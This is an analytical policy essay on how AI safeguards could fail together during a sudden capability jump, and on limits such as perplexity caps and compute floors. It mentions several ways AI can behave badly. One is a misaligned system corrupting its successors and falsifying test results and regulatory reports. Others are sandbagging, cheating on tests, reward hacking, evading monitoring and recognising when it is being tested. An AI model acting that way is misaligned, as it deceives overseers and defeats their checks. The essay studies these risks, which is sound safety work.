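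Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a jump, and that a jump breaks each safeguard with a probability of 90%. Each safeguard still fails 20% of the time overall. Reliability engineers use a "shock model" for cases like this. PTC's *Binomial Failure Rate Model*, a page from a software manual, gives the total failure probability of one component as:

Q = Q₁ + p · Q_SH + Q_LS

- Q₁ is the probability that the component fails independently.
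- Q_SH is the probability of a shock that may or may not break each component.
- p is the probability that such a shock breaks a given component.
- Q_LS is the probability of a "lethal" shock, which breaks every component for certain.

Here the shock is the jump, so p · Q_SH is 0.9 × 10%, or 9%. With no lethal shocks, Q₁ must be 11% to bring the total to 20%. No jump occurs in 90% of cases, so each safeguard fails in 11/90, or about 12.2%, of those cases.

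All four safeguards fail in 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, of jumps. Since a jump happens 10% of the time, this adds 6.56 percentage points to the overall chance that all four fail. Without a jump, all four fail in about 0.02% of cases. The total is about 6.6%, or one time in 15, about 41 times the figure for independent safeguards. Someone who examined each safeguard separately would find a 20% failure rate whether or not the safeguards were independent, and could easily miss the difference.

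| Invented case | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Four independent safeguards | 0.16% |
| 10% chance of a jump that breaks each with 90% probability | 6.6% |
| The same, but with half as many failures outside a jump | 6.6% |
| The same as the second row, plus a fifth safeguard like the others | 5.9% |
| The same as the second row, plus a fifth that fails 20% of the time, jump or no jump | 1.3% |
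| 1% chance of a jump, with each safeguard still failing 20% of the time | 0.8% |
| 10% chance of a jump that breaks each with only 50% probability, with the same 20% rate | 0.7% |

Making the safeguards work better in normal times barely changes the result, because almost all the joint failures happen during a jump. A fifth safeguard helps far more if a jump doesn't affect it. Dung and Mai similarly think technical research should often favour methods that fail under different conditions, even if those methods fail more often.

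Nobody knows the true probabilities. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks* notes that the failure rates of AI safety measures are harder to assess than those of nuclear plants, because AI systems have many more possible designs and ways to fail. The 10% chance of a jump is at the bottom of the range that forecasters gave for a runaway acceleration before 2029. The 90% is more questionable, because it fits the four-month version of the example better than the 17-month version, in which a prepared government or company could complete some responses in time.

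### How one failure leads to another

The shock model treats the safeguards as separate once a jump has begun, but the failure of one can also cause another to fail. If a developer wrongly decides that its models haven't crossed a threshold in the framework SB 53 requires it to follow, it may see no reason to report the acceleration, and the regulator may learn of it only much later.

A missed threshold could also leave the company's models easier to steal, because Anthropic's plans call for much stronger security once its models cross the threshold for automated research. If the weights were stolen, estimates of the company's lead would immediately be wrong. The weights could also be used to run automated researchers in a hidden data centre, which would make a chip agreement harder to enforce. One company's misjudgement could therefore weaken all four safeguards.

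Mistakes about the lead can also weaken more than one safeguard. A government that underestimates its lead may reject an agreement on chips and relax the rules for its own companies, which would then have less reason to report what they are doing.

AI systems could become another shared cause of failure. AISI notes that the more AI research is automated, the more each generation of systems shapes the next. Ord warns that a single system with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Company staff and regulators could receive the same false reassurance if such a system also helped prepare test results and regulatory reports.

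In the invented example, even if these links made the four safeguards always fail together in a jump, the total would rise only from 6.6% to 9%, because the jump already breaks most of them. The links could matter more at other times. Each safeguard fails in 11% of all cases without a jump, and if those failures always coincided, they alone would add 11 percentage points.

Shared information can also strengthen several safeguards at once. A reliable monthly figure for each company's pace of progress would help its staff judge their thresholds, governments see whether a lead was growing, and officials decide when to use emergency powers. But if everyone relied on the same figure and it was wrong, the error could make these safeguards fail together.

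### Why some safeguards might survive

If the safeguards fail months apart, an early failure can serve as a warning. In the 17-month example, a six-month reporting cycle falls behind by month 5. In 2026, METR published its doubts about Anthropic's threshold almost four months after the date of the models concerned. With the same delay, outsiders would learn of the reporting failure before month 9. If officials acted immediately, an emergency rule that took 90 days to put in place would take effect before month 12, when progress would be about 2.6 times as fast as at the start.

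An early failure may also be harmless. That one probably was, since METR judged that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A company could use such a failure to repair its process before building a more dangerous model. But Ord points out that if each new model is a much larger advance than the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that models of intermediate power would have done.

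Limits on chips could hold up better, because they work even if nobody notices a jump. A company with a fixed number of chips can't run more experiments just because its threshold team has misjudged the pace, although better software may let it get more from each chip. A software jump also couldn't quickly increase the chip supply. A limit on chips is therefore the best candidate of the four for the table's fifth safeguard, the one a jump leaves mostly unaffected. But the limit has to be in force before the jump, and it would protect much less if researchers could keep improving software on the chips they had.

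A jump might also be narrow. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could become superhuman in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics long before it does so generally. A jump in cybersecurity could cause thresholds and lead estimates for hacking to fail while leaving staff their usual time to test for biological risks. Even generally superhuman AI might not transform technology at once, because scientists would still have to run experiments and companies would still have to build supply chains for specialised materials. A narrow jump in AI research would be less reassuring, since it could soon cause jumps in other fields.

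### AI on the side of the safeguards

The calendar assumes that people respond no faster as AI improves, which is probably too pessimistic. Evaluators already use AI to check AI. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing badly on purpose in tests. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR added that extending the method as models rapidly became more capable would take considerable further work.

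Help of this kind could make reviews much shorter and let them start later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI took over 80% of the work in a six-month review and did it ten times as fast as people. The review would then take about seven weeks. It could start as late as month 14 and still pass the fourfold test, whereas without AI it would have to start by month 4. Even with infinitely fast AI, the review would take five weeks, because people would still do the other 20% of the work.

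The gains would be uneven, because AI can speed up log searches and software tests more easily than a vote, a court case or the construction of a secure building. Even in cybersecurity, where defence might keep pace with attack, Chan and colleagues note that the way organisations work could slow defenders. They also suggest that AI could help with politics itself, citing research by Tessler and colleagues on how it can help people find common ground in democratic debate. That might shorten negotiations, but the governments involved would still have to trust the AI.

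Ord expects automated research to speed up AI development more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's efforts to understand and respond to the risks. Unequal access to the best models could widen this gap, because outside evaluators and regulators may have only an older public version. Early access for evaluators would reduce this disadvantage, and governments could require it.

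AI help can also make the safeguards less independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines software development in which similar AI models write the code, defend it and test it. The model that writes the code can introduce a flaw that the other two also overlook. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

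The same could happen if a company, its outside evaluator and its regulator all relied on similar models to judge whether progress was too fast. Using models from different developers would help, but less as their errors became more alike. Human experts could provide a more independent check, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends for software, but would bring back much of the delay that AI had removed.

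## Could limits on the pace of progress protect them?

Rapid AI progress threatens all four safeguards, so limiting its pace could help even those that nobody can make faster. By December 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted such limits, but they disagreed about what to measure, and OpenAI hadn't put a number on its proposal. A limit could add months or years for the safeguards to work, but if it held back finished models while research continued, it could also cause a capability jump later.

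### What a limit has to specify

In the earlier calendar, a response came too late if software efficiency more than quadrupled before the response was complete. By that test, a six-month risk-report cycle is fast enough if efficiency takes at least three months to double, and a law that takes 12 months is fast enough if doubling takes at least six. Efficiency already doubles about every 4.5 months, so a limit that left time for new laws would have to slow today's progress by a quarter as well as keep it from accelerating.

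Slowing progress also reduces joint failure more than improving the safeguards one by one. In the invented example, all four safeguards failed together 6.6% of the time. Halving the chance of a jump, from 10% to 5%, would cut that to 3.3%, while halving how often the safeguards fail when there is no jump would make almost no difference.

A workable limit needs a measure of progress, a level developers may not yet pass, a test for when they may go further, and someone to enforce it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) sets out four options from the AI Futures Project.

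| Option | Example | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its compute |
| Lag | AI research uses only models from nine months ago | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | At most a 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

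The floors would leave 5% of compute for making models more capable. In Gan's scenario a company normally spends half its compute on this, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the floors would at first cut research to about a third of its normal speed. But compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so after 20 months 5% of compute would be as much as half was at the start. The lag would slow the feedback loop, because a company would have to wait nine months before using an improved model to help build the next one.

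Any rule about how AI companies use compute would give them an incentive to relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore prefer to count work that is hard to classify as capability research, because wrongly exempting it does more harm than wrongly including it. The simplest rule would count everything a company does as capability research, but the company would then have no exempt compute for safety research.

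### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposed a limit on the models themselves. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that he wrote this three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

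In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called on 30 November for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

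The suggested yardstick comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose a model reads the start of a line of code and gives the correct next token a probability of one half and the correct token after that one eighth. The geometric average of these probabilities is one quarter, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

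OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss on this test fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

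Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Perplexity also reflects software improvements, which a limit on training compute misses. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, below the threshold in California's law.

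Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, even though both models gave the whole word the same probability. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would therefore seem closer to any fixed limit. Measuring perplexity per character on the same text would remove this difference.

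### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. His main objection is that loss covers only the first stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index.

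| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. At Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, that gain would have taken more than a year and a half. Much of it came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

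A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved over the next three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit set now would restrict more than one set in 2023 would have.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open reasoning models built on base models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for closed models, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress, which would return Anthropic's doubled pace to roughly what it was before. But Ivanov isn't sure the figure would carry over, especially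 if companies under a cap put all their effort into later stages of training.

Kaplan expects they would, and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to get a good score without doing what its developers wanted. A cap meant to give safety researchers more time could therefore leave them with models that are harder to trust.

He also objects that developers could change the number by altering how they train or test a model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company might have honest reasons for a subtler change, such as training its models to predict several tokens at once.

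Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That speedup is closest to the cause of a jump, but it's hard to measure, as METR's range for Anthropic showed. Larsen and colleagues would accept a perplexity limit despite its faults if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because developers could improve the standard later. That seems right if companies treat the first limit as provisional, but less so if they use it to avoid stricter ones.

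### What the extra time has to achieve

Slower progress can increase the danger if nobody uses the extra time for safety research. In Gan's model, the risk from having a powerful AI system in use accumulates every month, while the risk from training a stronger one depends on how much capability the company adds. Spreading the same gains over more months adds to the first risk and leaves the second unchanged. A slowdown therefore reduces the total risk only if safety research lowers these risks by more than the delay adds.

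In the model, a regulator promises to enforce a ceiling on the monthly risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. It also promises to meet a deadline, under which no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise take the lead. In Gan's scenario, the final AI model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research. Reaching the permitted level requires halving the danger about 5.8 times. If a company devotes all its compute to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 30 with the permitted delay, so the regulator has a chance of keeping both promises.

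If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the same work would take about 34 months, and no policy could keep its promises on both danger and delay. Keeping both would require at least 57% of the assumed productivity, even with no compute set aside for development. Nobody has measured this productivity. A regulator that can't rule out a lower figure has to decide in advance whether it would rather accept more danger or a longer delay.

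Under Gan's preferred plan, a company would first devote all its compute to safety research, then follow its original development path. Because compute quadruples in a year, starting a year late means the company could follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The plan requires productivity to be at most 21% above the theoretical minimum. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything from the first two years.

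These probabilities come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds, because a steady hazard of 1% a month adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year.

### Who would stop first?

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change which company led. Whoever continued while the others stopped could take the lead, so every participant would have a strong incentive to cheat. A credible pause would also need agreed rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

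OpenAI has shown that a company can pause briefly on its own. The Rupture Brief reports that, according to Altman and Brockman, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its top models for a time in September "at a real competitive cost". In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous.

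A pause by American companies alone would be useful only for a limited time. The AI Futures Project estimates that if AI progress stopped in the leading country, its closest rival would catch up in about a year, or much sooner if the rival's progress accelerated. A national pause could therefore provide time to negotiate an agreement, but couldn't replace one.

A perplexity limit would be easy to break in secret. Each company currently scores its models on its own private code, and Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier. A company could train a model beyond the limit and use it only for internal research. Inspectors who tracked chips might see that a training run had taken place, but not what loss it reached. Kaplan's post raises the idea of placing evaluators inside companies, where they could check the loss of unreleased models directly.

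In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive has led the calls for pacing, was also winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader benefits from a rule that keeps everyone in their current position. A limit may still be a good idea, but this is a reason for people outside the companies to set it. Anthropic's chief executive partly accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation.

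### A jump under the limit

A jump could happen even if every company obeyed the limits. Under a cap on finished models, researchers could keep finding better methods without using them in a frontier training run. If efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, a 16-fold improvement would accumulate during an 18-month cap. A company could apply all of it in its first run after the cap ended, and someone who stole the methods could apply them sooner. The cap would then have delayed a jump and perhaps made it larger.

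Larsen and colleagues call this stored progress an overhang and recommend limiting research on training methods too. Most other ways of slowing AI also create an overhang. Under the compute floors, for example, a company could quickly move its chips back to capability research. Larsen and colleagues still think a delay is worthwhile unless the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Lifting the limit gradually would make the burst smaller.

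The permitted step could also be too large. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 lowers perplexity only from about 2.1 to 2.0, but Pachocki expects abilities he can't name to appear in that range. According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Smaller steps with tests in between would help, but people can test only for abilities they have thought of. The limit would also have to apply to capability after reinforcement learning, or developers could repeat the rise from GPT-4o to o3 without exceeding it.

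Somebody has to decide that the next step is safe before allowing it. Pachocki expects today's methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it's safe to resume. If he is right, a limit that required such evidence would last until governments or companies lost patience with it. A weaker requirement, such as a fixed amount of safety research, would be easier to meet but might provide little evidence of safety.

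### Building resilience instead

A limit on pace gives the people running safeguards more warning, while resilience speeds up their response or reduces the damage. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It doesn't require rivals to cooperate or anyone to measure progress correctly. A power company that repairs its software quickly is safer whether the attacker uses a stolen model, a foreign one or one that anyone can download.

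Such efforts could start with cybersecurity. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic says the bottleneck has since moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Suppose attackers get an ability four months after defenders first see it. An organisation that takes six months to install fixes would be exposed for two months, while one that takes a month would have three months to spare.

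Resilience would help much less against the catastrophe in Gan's model, because nobody could recover from an irreversible loss of control. It would also be slow to build where it depends on physical work, such as replacing old equipment in hospitals. A limit on pace could provide time for that work, but somebody would still have to pay for it and finish it before the limit ended.
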